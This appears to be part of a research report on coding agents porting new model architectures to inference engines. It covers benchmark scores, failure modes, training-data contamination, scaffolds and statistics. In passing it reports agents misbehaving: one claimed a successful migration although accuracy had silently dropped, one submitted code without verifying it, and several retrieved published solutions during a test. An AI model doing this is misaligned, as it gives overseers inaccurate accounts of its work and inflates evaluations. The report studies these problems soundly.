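All twelve tasks in Huang and colleagues' study are new-model support in the strict sense. Each task paired one of the three small models from their survey of support delays (Qwen3.5-2B, Gemma4-E2B-it and MiniCPM-V 4.6) with one of four combinations of engine and processor. MNN ran on the phone's CPU, while llama.cpp and MLC-LLM ran on its GPU through the programming interfaces Vulkan and OpenCL, respectively. ExecuTorch ran on a Qualcomm neural processor through QNN, Qualcomm's own software.

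If an engine already supported the model on that processor, the researchers went back to the commit just before the support was added and barred the agent from looking up the later code. If it didn't, they used the latest version of the engine. Going by the survey, as many as nine of the twelve tasks may have been forward tasks of this second type. These had no existing solution, so there was no guarantee that every task was possible in the time allowed. The researchers' own system, which prepares knowledge about each engine in advance, completed nine of the twelve, so at least nine were possible.

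The agent had five hours and received the engine's code, the checkpoint, the processor settings and validation scripts. Because agents often stop too soon on jobs this long, the researchers restarted them automatically until the port passed or time ran out. This is more generous than the SGLang test, where the agent decides when it has finished and learns nothing about the hidden tests.

OpenAI's Codex ran GPT-5.6 Sol. The other three agents ran DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much cheaper model. They were SWE-Agent, OpenCode, and a version of OpenCode with two additions: CodeGraph, which maps how the parts of a repository refer to each other, and AgenTracer, which diagnoses failed runs. The researchers recorded how many of the twelve ports got through each stage:

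| Agent | Export | Text on the desktop computer | Text and images on the desktop computer | Text on the phone | Text and images on the phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| OpenCode | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenCode with additions | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| SWE-Agent | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is the final score, because a port has to work on the phone with every type of input the model accepts. Codex completed four ports, both versions of OpenCode completed one, and SWE-Agent completed none.

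Codex failed half of its tasks at export, the first stage, and two more on images. Everything that worked on the desktop computer also worked on the phone. The DeepSeek agents had much more trouble with the phone. OpenCode with additions tied Codex on the desktop, with four ports working with images, but only one of those four worked on the phone.

With only twelve tasks, these scores are very imprecise. Four successes in twelve are consistent with a true success rate of about 10% to 65%, and one success in twelve is consistent with any rate up to 38%. Codex also differs from the other agents in its model and its software, so the scores don't show which of these made it better.

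Both studies tested GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Sol passed 50% of its attempts at the SGLang family and 33% of the phone ports. DeepSeek V4 Flash passed 39% of the SGLang attempts, but no more than 8% of the phone ports with any of its three agents. These results are consistent with phone ports being harder, particularly for a weaker model, but they are weak evidence on their own because the tasks and the software around the models were different.

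Time was also much tighter in the phone study. Codex took an average of 4.82 hours per task, of the five allowed. Its four successes must have averaged at least 4.4 hours, even if all eight failures used the full five. Some of the failures might well have succeeded with a few more hours. The SGLang attempts rarely came close to their limits of 210 minutes and 350 steps. Only 42 of 1,749 failed by reaching a limit, so more time would have changed little for them as a whole.

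### How the attempts fail

Before the main experiment, Huang and colleagues ran a pilot with only MiniCPM-V 4.6. Six agents each tried to add the model to MNN on the CPU, llama.cpp on Vulkan and ExecuTorch on QNN. Of the 18 attempts, only OpenCode's on MNN succeeded. That attempt targeted the CPU, so the agent didn't have to deal with the more complicated compilers for GPUs and neural processors.

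Many agents failed because they made only some of the necessary changes. On MNN, an agent called CodePlan edited the model's configuration but left out the code for images and the code that runs on the phone. SWE-Agent changed parts of the model without carrying the changes through both the exporter and the runtime. In the main experiment, SWE-Agent and OpenCode each left out a required piece in three of the twelve tasks, and in five more they made mistakes in the computation graph. These agents can usually find a relevant file and edit it sensibly, but they have more trouble working out what else in the engine depends on that edit.

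The SGLang results support the same conclusion. In 437 of the 669 failed attempts that the tests could score, the agent's code passed some of the tests for the new behaviour and broke nothing that the other tests covered, so the typical failure was a feature that partly worked. Tasks whose tests cover several parts of the engine, such as input handling and model execution, also had a lower pass rate (48%) than tasks confined to one part (69%).

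Failed solutions also tend to be shorter than the human ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's failed attempts had a median of 651 fewer lines of code than the human solution, while its successful attempts had a median of 69 fewer. This suggests that agents leave things out, though Williams and colleagues warn that the failures and successes come from different tasks. If the failures come mostly from big tasks, more code could be missing simply because those tasks require more of it.

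Kernels pose a different problem, because an agent may know that an operation is missing and still be unable to write a correct version of it. The clearest case is the linear attention kernel that Qwen3.5-2B needs on llama.cpp's Vulkan backend. SWE-Agent never reached the kernel because it overlooked an unsupported operation during export. Codex and both versions of OpenCode reached it, but all three failed there. They kept checking their work by running the whole model. A wrong output shows that there is a mistake but gives little help in finding the faulty line in a kernel. Testing the kernel alone on small inputs would have narrowed the search.

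The chip maker's tools can make this trial and error too slow to work. All four agents failed to export MiniCPM-V 4.6 to ExecuTorch for the Qualcomm processor. Each change to the graph required another long round of preparation by QNN, and the agents ran out of time while still making changes. A programmer who had worked with QNN before might have needed far fewer rounds.

Some agents stop before they have checked their work. In the pilot, Codex gave up on MNN with an incomplete build and never tried the model on the phone, although Codex itself was running the strongest model in the study. This failure is easier to fix than a missing kernel. The main experiment used automatic restarts to address it.

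*XStack* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on a related kind of port, moving 20 machine-learning projects from PyTorch on GPUs to JAX, Google's library for numerical computing, on Google's TPU chips. The agents had to reproduce each project's published result, which usually meant training a model from scratch. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 15 of the 20 projects and GPT-5.6 Sol on nine. Together, the seven agents succeeded in 44 of 140 attempts.

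Cai and colleagues noticed that Opus ran the original experiment to the end and compared its result with the published one before submitting its work. On a project called nanochat, Sol estimated that a full run would take a few hours and submitted the code without doing it. Checking is slow and expensive. Opus spent an average of 8.7 hours and $92 on each project, compared with one hour and $16 for Sol. Opus also beat Sol by a wide margin on SGLang's enablement tasks. Williams and colleagues gave both models the same simple scaffold for those tasks and didn't test whether more careful checking explains the gap.

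An agent's own opinion of its progress is a weak substitute for a check. *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents* (2026) recorded what an agent expected to achieve before each attempt at a similar migration, and 40 of 57 attempts fell short. The agent's final reports were much more reliable, and in the nine projects it completed, it never claimed more than the researchers found. But in a separate test on four chips, it reported success even though the migrated model had silently lost accuracy.

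### Newer models

The strongest models in both studies date from around July 2026. Neither study includes Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, so the reported success rates are probably already out of date. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, shows how quickly scores can move: Claude Fable 5.1 averages 29.1% and Fable 5.2 averages 54.6%. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, averages 44.2%. The tasks range from software to physical engineering, so these scores can't be converted into a success rate for adding models to an engine.

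*SWE-GPU-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the end of November, is closer in subject. It has 417 tasks drawn from accepted changes to 30 GPU software projects, including the kernel library FlashInfer and the GPU programming language Triton. More than half of the tasks involve files in at least two programming languages, as many ports do. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, both running in Codex, solved 58.3% and 58.0% of the tasks. These models are newer than those in the SGLang and phone studies, but they still fail about four in ten tasks. The best current models would probably pass more than 35% of attempts at SGLang's three new-model tasks, but the results on other benchmarks don't show how many more.

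## Could the model already know the answer, or look it up?

In most tests of this work, researchers take a version of an engine from before it supported some model and ask an agent to add the support that human developers have since written and published. An agent could pass without working much out for itself. The underlying model may have seen the finished port in training, or the agent may download it during the run. The repository or the reference code may also contain something so similar that the agent has little left to do.

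### Memory, lookup and precedent

Contamination is the exposure of a model to a task's solution before or during a test, and training on the port is one form of it. This can happen unintentionally, because companies train models on large amounts of public code and the main inference engines are public. A model breaks no rule by using what it has learned, and a user who just wants a working port has no reason to object. But a pass is then weak evidence that the model could port an architecture nobody has ported before, which is what a day-zero test is meant to measure.

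A programmer who needs Gemma 4 in SGLang should normally install the new version once SGLang supports it. In a test, an agent that downloads the finished port is copying. That is cheating if the rules forbid it. Otherwise, the score partly measures how well the agent searches.

Engineers adding a model to an engine ordinarily work from a similar one that it already supports and read the Transformers code. llama.cpp's guide refers human contributors to existing graphs. Similarly, the system that Huang and colleagues built finds the supported models closest to the new one, works out the differences and plans its changes from them. A test without any precedents would not resemble the job. But a close precedent makes a pass weaker evidence of coding ability, since an agent that adds a slightly altered Llama to an engine full of Llama variants has shown less than one that writes a new kind of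 attention.

A finished port for a different engine is harder to classify. Moving a model from vLLM to SGLang mostly means swapping components, so an agent that can read vLLM's port has a much easier job than one that has only the Transformers version, but programmers routinely work this way. Among the phone engines, llama.cpp could run MiniCPM-V 4.6 on release day, while MNN still had no support for it when Huang and colleagues did their survey. There was no published MNN port to copy, but there was a worked example in another C++ engine. Whoever sets the test should decide beforehand whether such examples are allowed, and publish the rule with the score.

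### What agents did with an internet connection

Williams and colleagues ran a pilot of their SGLang benchmark in which the agents had internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna each attempted all 53 tasks once at each of three levels of reasoning effort, and the researchers then searched the logs. They counted a request to any public host outside the sandbox as an external request. They counted the solution as retrieved only if the log contained material from the task's own pull request, or the public version of a file that the human solution had changed. The table shows how many of the 53 tasks involved each.

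| Model | External request, medium effort | External request, high effort | External request, second-highest effort | Solution retrieved, medium effort | Solution retrieved, high effort | Solution retrieved, second-highest effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 8 | 16 | 22 | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| Terra | 7 | 6 | 20 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Luna | 2 | 7 | 18 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| At least one of the three | 9 | 18 | 29 | 2 | 8 | 17 |

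At the second-highest effort, at least one model made an external request on 54.7% of the tasks, and at least one retrieved solution material on 32.1%. No single model retrieved it on more than nine tasks, so the models often retrieved it for different tasks. Both rates generally rose with effort, though Sol retrieved solutions slightly more often at high effort than at the next level up. An agent that works longer probably has more chances to search. The pilot did not include maximum effort, where all three models got their best scores.

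These figures measure how often agents retrieved a solution, not how much it helped them, and some of those attempts might have passed without it. But if agents can retrieve the answer to as many as a third of the tasks, nobody can interpret an open-book score without reading the logs.

For all their other runs, Williams and colleagues therefore blocked the public web, including the repositories the tasks came from, and left only Hugging Face open. They audited the log of every run and found that the block had stopped every attempt at prohibited access, so they didn't have to discard any runs for that reason. These runs are a little harder than the real job, in which a programmer can look up documentation.

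Blocking the web isn't quite enough, because Git, the system that stores the code, keeps every version. A full copy of an engine may therefore include commits made after the agent's intended start date, and the agent could find the port among them with a single command, even offline. Huang and colleagues forbid their agents to open later commits or search the web for later code. Deleting the later commits from the agent's copy would be safer than relying on a rule.

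Sealing the sandbox does not remove what the model learned in training. If the port was in the training data, the model may remember some of it even without network access. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their closed-book runs cannot rule out earlier exposure to SGLang's code.

### How much memory has helped on SWE-bench

The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a model must fix a bug that the developers of a popular Python project fixed long ago. OpenAI assembled it in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description. Opus 4.5 reproduced, word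 for word, a comment from the code the fix changed. OpenAI chose these examples from the most severe cases, so they don't show how many of the 500 tasks a model has memorized.

GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included the detail that the web framework Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1. So a model can benefit from memory without remembering a whole patch. In a port, remembering one detail could be just as useful, such as whether the ported model normalizes its queries before or after the rotation that encodes position.

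Memory is hard to separate from skill. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models only the description of a bug and asked which file needed changing. The models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and up to 53% on projects outside the benchmark. A model can evidently guess many file names from the description, so only the gap between the two figures suggests memory.

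Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, used the history of the code instead. They first tested whether a model had trained on a given project. They chose snippets that recur in the project, are rare elsewhere and are hard to guess from context, then gave the model the beginning of each and counted exact completions. If a model that had never seen the project would complete a snippet with probability *P*<sub>0</sub>, the chance of at least *k* hits in *n* tries is

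*p* = Σ<sub>i=k…n</sub> C(*n*, *i*) *P*<sub>0</sub><sup>i</sup> (1 − *P*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>n−i</sup>

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* tries out of *n*. With *P*<sub>0</sub> at 8%, for example, six or more hits in 20 tries would happen by luck only about 0.4% of the time. Every closed model they analysed tested positive for every project. They then checked whether each fix was still in the project's code just before the model's training cutoff. If it was, the model had very probably trained on it.

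For most of the ten best entries on the leaderboard, this left 174 of the 500 tasks as probably clean. The entries scored 5.2% to 11.8% lower on those tasks than on the full set, in relative terms; one that ran Claude 4 Sonnet fell from 70% to 62%. Memory doesn't explain all of the drop, because the clean set is harder. Tasks that take a person one to four hours make up 14% of the clean set but 8% of the full set. On those longer tasks, every entry's score still fell by more than 20%, but the samples are very small. A typical entry went from solving 14 of 42 tasks to 6 of 25. The overall drop has also shrunk as models have improved, from 42.5% for a 2023 model to 5.2% for a 2025 model.

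Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, disguised the projects by renaming files, classes and functions, reordering definitions, rewording the task descriptions, and rewriting code near the bug without changing what it did. The scores of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score fell the most, but they tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Where they tested the changes separately, renaming accounted for most of the effect. In one Django task, the agent arrived at the same patch either way, but it took 217 actions with the disguise and 37 without it.

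To check whether strange names alone make code harder to work with, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and that model's score stayed at 17.27%. The model solved only 19 tasks, so the check could have missed a drop of a few points. The disguise also removes general familiarity with a project, like that of a programmer who has used Django for years, so some of the loss is not contamination in the sense of having seen the answer.

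In the two studies, models from 2025 and 2026 lost about 4 to 14 percentage points, which is probably an upper estimate of the effect of remembered solutions. The effect could be smaller for ports, because most SWE-bench fixes date from before 2023, whereas the SGLang ports were months old when Williams and colleagues used them, and a port of several hundred lines is harder to remember than a short fix. But it could also be larger, because an engine normally keeps a model's code for as long as it supports the model, so by Wu and colleagues' reasoning almost any port from before the training cutoff would count as contaminated. Several libraries may also contain versions of the same model, and language models remember text better when it recurs in their training data.

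### Merge dates and training cutoffs

How much of this applies to the published tests depends on whether the code was merged before each model's cutoff. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* gives February 16, 2026 as Sol's knowledge cutoff, and Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* gives May 2026 as the cutoff for Opus's training data. SGLang's developers merged the changes behind the 53 tasks between December 2025 and mid-July 2026, so Opus could have seen many more of these changes than Sol.

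The phone study, which appears to include three replays, has more exact dates.

| Replayed port | When the code became public | Before Sol's cutoff? | Before Opus 5's cutoff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B on MNN (CPU) | March 2 | no | yes |
| Qwen3.5-2B on MLC-LLM (GPU) | March 8 | no | yes |
| Gemma4-E2B-it on MNN (CPU) | April 9 | no | yes |
| Gemma 4 on SGLang | probably April 2 or soon after | no | probably |
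| Qwen3.5 on SGLang | probably close to the model's release | unclear | probably |
| SDAR on SGLang | December 2025 or later | unclear | unclear |

Codex ran Sol in the phone study, so probably none of the four successes came from a remembered port. The study didn't use Opus 5, which would have been a worse choice because all three replayed ports were public before its training data ended. A training cutoff doesn't guarantee that a model hasn't seen newer material, since companies may add some in the later stages of training, but it is the best evidence outsiders have.

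On SGLang, the dates suggest that Opus may also lead Sol at model and backend enablement because it saw more of the answers in training. But the other tasks in the benchmark come from the same months, so if exposure helped much, Opus should lead on those too, and it doesn't. Sol passed 83% of its attempts outside that family, and Opus passed 76%. Ports might still be easier to remember than, for example, changes to a scheduler. Scoring tasks from before and after each model's cutoff separately would give a better answer.

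### How long the release-day advantage lasts

A forward task avoids these problems because there is no solution yet to remember or download. Release-day tasks are therefore free of contamination in this narrow sense, except when library developers had early access and published their code first.

The claim covers only the port itself. The new model's developer may have described the design in an earlier paper or used most of it in an earlier model. Qwen3.5's linear attention, for example, was already in Qwen3-Next, so a coding model with a recent cutoff could have learned a good deal about it without seeing any code for Qwen3.5. A programmer would use such precedent too, but it makes the work less new than the release date suggests.

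Lookup can become possible within hours of release. In the phone survey, four of the twelve combinations had public code on the first day. An agent with web access that starts that evening may find a finished port, perhaps for the engine it is working on.

The task guards against memorized answers only until the next round of training. Gemma 4 came out on April 2, 2026. Opus 5, whose training data run into May, came out on July 24, so a model that could have trained on ports of Gemma 4 appeared in less than four months. From then on, the task is an ordinary replay, and each new generation of models is more likely to have trained on the answer.

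This makes it harder to track progress over time. A benchmark gives every model the same questions, but a port is a fair test only for models trained before it existed. Testers can fairly compare today's models on today's release, but a later model may have trained on that port. If they test the later model on a newer release, the scores may not be comparable because the new architecture may be easier or harder to port. Testers can instead rerun the old models alongside the new one on each fresh task, which costs more and works only while the old models' owners still offer them.

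### When a model writes its own support

Testing on release day doesn't rule out prior exposure when a model writes framework support for its own architecture. The developer has code for running the model before training begins, and may write fast inference code during training. Either could end up in the training data, along with internal documents that explain the design. The model would then be porting an architecture it had already seen in training.

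Outsiders can't check whether a model was trained on its developer's internal code. Anthropic, for example, describes the training data of Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a proprietary mix that includes "public and private datasets" and synthetic data from other models. This description is too general to show whether the company's own code was included. Wu and colleagues' method doesn't help, because it needs a public history of the code for comparison. Questioning the model would be little better, because if it recited something that looked like internal code, only the developer would know whether it was accurate.

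Such training would make the result a poor guide to how the model handles unfamiliar architectures, though the port would be no less useful and a developer might have good reasons for the training. A partial check would be to have the model and its rivals port the model's own architecture and several others of similar difficulty. If the model beat its rivals by a wide margin only on its own architecture, prior exposure would be a likely explanation, but with so few tasks the margin would have to be very wide.

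### What the remedies can fix

Checking out the commit before support was added removes the solution from the agent's working files. Any replay needs this step, and both the SGLang and phone studies took it. The model may still remember the solution from training, and it can still look it up unless the tester also blocks access to the web and later commits.

Forward tasks address the risk of the model remembering the answer or looking it up. But if every agent fails, the tester can't tell whether the port was hard or impossible, because there is no human solution to check against.

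Canary strings are much weaker protection for ports. A canary is a fixed, distinctive string that benchmark makers put in their files so that companies assembling training data can find and remove them. A model that later reproduces the string was probably trained on those files. Williams and colleagues put a canary in every task's configuration file and in two other documents. But the human solutions were in SGLang's public repository before the benchmark existed, and those files have no canary, so a company could filter out every marked file and still train on every solution.

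Rewriting the question has a similar weakness. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes restructuring existing code, bases those tasks on real pull requests. Experts write new instructions and grading criteria, but the original code remains in the public history. In Chen and colleagues' tests, rewording alone left two models' scores unchanged and lowered a third's by two points. Renaming things inside the engine might work better, as it did on SWE-bench, but the checkpoint's configuration and tensor names would still reveal which model the agent was porting.

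Testers can also look for signs of memorization after the test. *SWE Atlas* compares the agents' successful patches with the human ones, since recitation would produce a cluster of nearly identical patches. It lists low similarity scores, between 0.08 and 0.16, for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 on test-writing tasks. According to *SWE Atlas*, Anthropic screened SWE-bench problems for signs of memorization when it released Opus 4.7, and left the suspicious ones out of its headline scores. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) proposes running the same task in separate sessions, since a memorized answer should come out the same each time while a reasoned one should vary. These checks would be less informative for ports. Two translations of the same Transformers file into the same engine will look alike even if neither was memorized, because the reference code and the engine's conventions leave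 little room for variation.

A model can't remember or look up the answers while the tasks stay private. Williams and colleagues suggest adding a private set to their benchmark in the future. Its tasks can't be copied from public ports, because the answers would still be public. Testing a closed model also sends the tasks to the company that owns it, so the tester has to trust that company not to train on them.

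The remaining option is to write new tasks. In February 2026 OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs that models had memorized the tasks, but it later withdrew the advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, for instance because tests require details missing from the instructions. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write benchmarks for testing models instead of converting old pull requests. DeepSWE, from July 2026, takes a similar approach. Its 113 long tasks are set in existing repositories, and its makers call them original. Williams and colleagues list it as one of the few benchmarks that also run closed-book.

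The equivalent for an inference engine would be an architecture that somebody invents for the test and never publishes. It wouldn't need expensive training, because the reference and the port can both load the same random weights and their logits should still agree. The tester could also choose how unusual to make it, from a rearranged Llama to a new kind of attention. But nobody would be waiting to use the result, so the test would lose the practical value of a real port.

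## How much of the result is due to the software around the model?

The software around a model, called its scaffold, can greatly affect the result, but general-purpose scaffolds usually score about the same. The biggest gain came from a scaffold with prepared knowledge of the engine. On the phone ports, it raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's success rate from one in twelve to nine in twelve.

### Swapping one general-purpose tool for another

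In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) point out that companies now train their models to use the tools in their own scaffolds. Williams and colleagues gave every model the same plain scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, which could have put some of them at a disadvantage. To check, they reran the two leading models in their makers' tools. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 75.5% to 73.6% in OpenAI's Codex, three fewer successes in 159 attempts, and Claude Opus 5 went from 75.5% to 69.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code, nine fewer in 159. Both tools worked faster than mini-SWE-agent but cost more per task. The limit of 350 steps applied only to mini-SWE-agent, so it can't explain why the makers' tools did no better.

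Even the 5.7-point drop for Opus could be chance. Williams and colleagues give its score in mini-SWE-agent a margin of ±4 points, calculated as 1.96 *s* / √3, where *s* is the standard deviation of the three runs' scores. But the 1.96 multiplier is right only for many runs. For three runs, the standard multiplier, from Student's *t* distribution, is 4.30, which makes the margin about ±9 points. The comparison also covers all 53 tasks, only three of which add a new model, so the choice of tool could matter more for ports than these figures suggest.

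Two runs with the same scaffold also differ, and Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, used that difference as a yardstick. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified. On the 45 hardest tasks, repeating a run with nothing changed altered the outcome of 13% of the tasks, and so did changing the scaffold. Changing the model altered 26%. (All three figures are medians.)

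*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The task accounted for 32% of the variation in success, the model for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%. The model's share is small partly because two of the three models were almost equally good.

Scaffolds differ much more in token use than in pass rate. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that the same model's pass rate differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, while the number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

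Some combinations of model and scaffold do work badly. Liu and Han found that OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds with the model Qwen3.8-27B, probably because it doesn't continue a response that reaches the length limit. With another model, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hardest tasks. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), switching from mini-SWE-agent to another scaffold didn't raise any model's score, and switching to Codex lowered GLM-5.3-Flash's score by 29 points.

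How the software handles long conversations can matter too. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited an agent to 20,480 tokens of context. The agent solved 43 of 169 tasks with the ordinary scaffold and 72 with a version that shortened old tool results and reacted when the agent got stuck. A port that produces hours of build logs might run out of room even with a much larger context.

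### How EngineAgent works

EngineAgent, the system Huang and colleagues built for phone engines, does much of its work before the new model is released. It starts from CodeGraph, a code map that one version of OpenCode also had in their experiment. CodeGraph doesn't record what any piece of code does for a language model.

An agent therefore sorts the code into the nine layers described earlier, from chat template to kernel, separately for the exporter and for the runtime on the phone. For each layer, it starts with some code that clearly belongs there and follows the connections to find the rest. It also separates the versions for different processors. Another agent, which cannot edit anything, checks the resulting index. An agent adding a new kind of attention can then use the index to find all the code that handles attention.

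EngineAgent also prepares a set of procedures for each engine. Agents work out how to convert a model, build the program, copy both to a phone and run them, then test the procedure on a model that the engine already supports. They also write tests for each layer and record the failures they encounter and how they fixed them. This makes later failures easier to interpret, because if a build procedure that worked for one model fails for another, the fault is probably in the new code.

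When the new model arrives, three agents share the work:

- The builder works from the most similar supported models and changes the engine one layer at a time.
- The auditor runs each layer's tests and looks for missing pieces. If something fails, it reports the earliest layer that went wrong.
- The debugger reproduces failures and suggests fixes when the builder gets stuck.

Once every layer passes, the auditor tests the whole model on the phone. Finally, a program with no AI in it compares the logits with those of the PyTorch reference.

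This approach worked on two ports that all four other agents had failed to complete. For Qwen3.5-2B on llama.cpp's Vulkan backend, EngineAgent tested the linear attention kernel separately from the rest of the model and finished the port in about 4.5 hours. For MiniCPM-V 4.6 on the Qualcomm processor, it used its index to find the right part of the exporter and completed the slow export within two attempts.

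### What the preparation added

Huang and colleagues ran EngineAgent with both models they had used in the general-purpose agents. For each model, the table compares EngineAgent with the best of those agents.

| Model | Scaffold | Ports completed | Average time per task | Average model fees per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | OpenCode | 1 of 12 | 4.78 hours | $2.28 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | EngineAgent | 9 of 12 | 3.82 hours | $1.53 |
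| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 4 of 12 | 4.82 hours | $14.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | EngineAgent | 9 of 12 | 4.16 hours | $11.29 |

OpenCode completed no more ports with CodeGraph than without it, so a general map of the code was not enough.

Preparation adds a small cost. The index and procedures together cost $2.87 to $3.93 in model fees for each engine, and updating them after a change to MNN cost about seven cents on average. These figures exclude the time of the researchers, who had to understand phone engines well enough to define the nine layers.

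Huang and colleagues also removed each part of the preparation in turn. Without the index, EngineAgent completed 3 of the 12 ports and spent an average of 271 turns exploring the code, up from 42. Without the tested procedures, it completed 5 and had 83 build and debugging failures, up from 11. The researchers did not test a version without the separate builder, debugger and auditor, so their results don't show how much that division of labour contributes.

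The nine successes may somewhat overstate how well EngineAgent works. The pilot study that guided its design used MiniCPM-V 4.6 with three of the four engines, and those three combinations are also in the final test. A model that the designers had never worked with would be a better test.

### What twelve tasks can establish

Scores from twelve tasks are very uncertain. A common way to show this is the Wilson interval, which gives a range of plausible success rates. If an agent succeeds on a fraction *p* of *n* tasks, the 95% interval is

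[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

The 95% confidence interval is about 14% to 61% for 4 successes in 12, and about 47% to 91% for 9 in 12. (The 10% to 65% given earlier for 4 in 12 comes from a more cautious method.) The overlap between these intervals doesn't settle whether EngineAgent is better than Codex, because both scaffolds attempted the same twelve tasks. They should be compared task by task, and only the tasks where their outcomes differ give evidence about which is better.

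Suppose EngineAgent, running Sol, completed the same four ports as Codex and five more. If the scaffolds were equally good, each of those five differences would be equally likely to favour either one, and the probability that all five would favour the same scaffold is 2 × (1/2)<sup>5</sup>, or about 6%. If Codex completed some ports that EngineAgent failed, the evidence is weaker, and the probability of a gap at least this large could be as high as 23%. So the improvement for Sol is large but could still be luck.

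The evidence is much stronger for DeepSeek V4 Flash. EngineAgent completed at least eight ports that OpenCode failed, and OpenCode completed at most one that EngineAgent failed. If the two scaffolds were equally good, a result this lopsided would occur no more than about 2% of the time.

The same calculation gives 3% to 15% for losing the index and at least 12.5% for losing the procedures. The twelve results therefore can't show that the index matters more than the procedures, although the jumps in exploration and in build failures suggest that both help.

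These calculations all treat the tasks as independent, but they aren't, because they combine only three models with four engines. Huang and colleagues also report no repeated runs. Liu and Han calculate that even with 45 tasks, a test would detect a real difference of 13 points between scaffolds only about half the time. Twelve tasks can reveal only very large effects, such as DeepSeek's gain of 67 points.

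### Why preparation mattered so much here

Other studies of prepared knowledge have had mixed results. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested written procedures for 87 specialist tasks. The average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5% with the procedures, but the gain was 28.8 percentage points in natural science and only 11.6 in software engineering. They suggest that procedures help most with work that is rare in a model's training data.

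*Signal or Noise?* (Yang and Fan, 2026) found that public procedures for web development slightly lowered scores. Many projects include a file that describes the code for agents, and Gloaguen and colleagues found that these files raised costs by over 20% without significantly improving success. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found that agents failed because they couldn't write the necessary code, and that more information about the repository didn't help.

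These results are compatible if preparation helps mainly when an agent lacks information it can't easily find during the task. An agent can read a Python project itself, and it has seen a lot of web development in training. It has seen much less about export to a Qualcomm processor, where each wrong guess also means a long wait. By the same reasoning, preparation should help less with SGLang than with a phone engine, since the agent can run and debug everything on one machine. But Williams and colleagues compared only general-purpose scaffolds, so an index and tested procedures might still raise scores on SGLang.

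Checking the preparation probably matters too. When agents in *SkillsBench* wrote their own procedures before starting, they scored 8 to 12 points lower than with no procedures, partly because some procedures were wrong but written with confidence. Agents also wrote EngineAgent's procedures, but first had to get them working on a real phone with a supported model.

Some engine makers already supply this kind of help. Modular's *Bring up a model with MAX skills* describes procedures an agent can follow to build a new architecture from a similar one, trace wrong outputs and measure the finished model's accuracy. A test that forbids such help isolates the model's contribution better but is less like the real job.

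### Two models with the same score

DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol both completed nine ports with EngineAgent. They also tied at every earlier stage, where each exported ten models and got ten running on the desktop computer. But Sol had scored 75% and DeepSeek 55% on SGLang's 53 tasks when both used the same plain scaffold.

The models may have tied because EngineAgent removes the part of the job on which they differ. If Sol is better at working out what to change in an unfamiliar engine, an index of the relevant code takes away much of that advantage. Both models may instead have reached a ceiling, since most of the tasks had no existing solution and the last three ports may have been impossible within five hours. The tie could also be luck. If we treat the two scores as independent samples, the real success rates could differ by up to about 33 points in either direction.

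The score of nine out of twelve measures EngineAgent and a model together. That combined score matters to someone who wants a working port, and DeepSeek with EngineAgent completed more than twice as many ports as Sol with Codex at about a tenth of the model fees. Li and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect. With procedures, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 44.7%, slightly above the 42.1% that Claude Opus 4.7 scored without them in the same scaffold.

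Comparing models' programming ability requires using the same scaffold and tasks hard enough to separate the models. It would also help to report results with and without preparation such as an index, to show whether a model can make a good plan or only follow one.

### Effort and repeated attempts

A model's effort setting can change its score more than most changes of scaffold. Williams and colleagues ran five models at five effort settings on all 53 SGLang tasks, each time in mini-SWE-agent:

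| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra high | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.4% | 68.6% | 73.6% | 72.3% | 75.5% |
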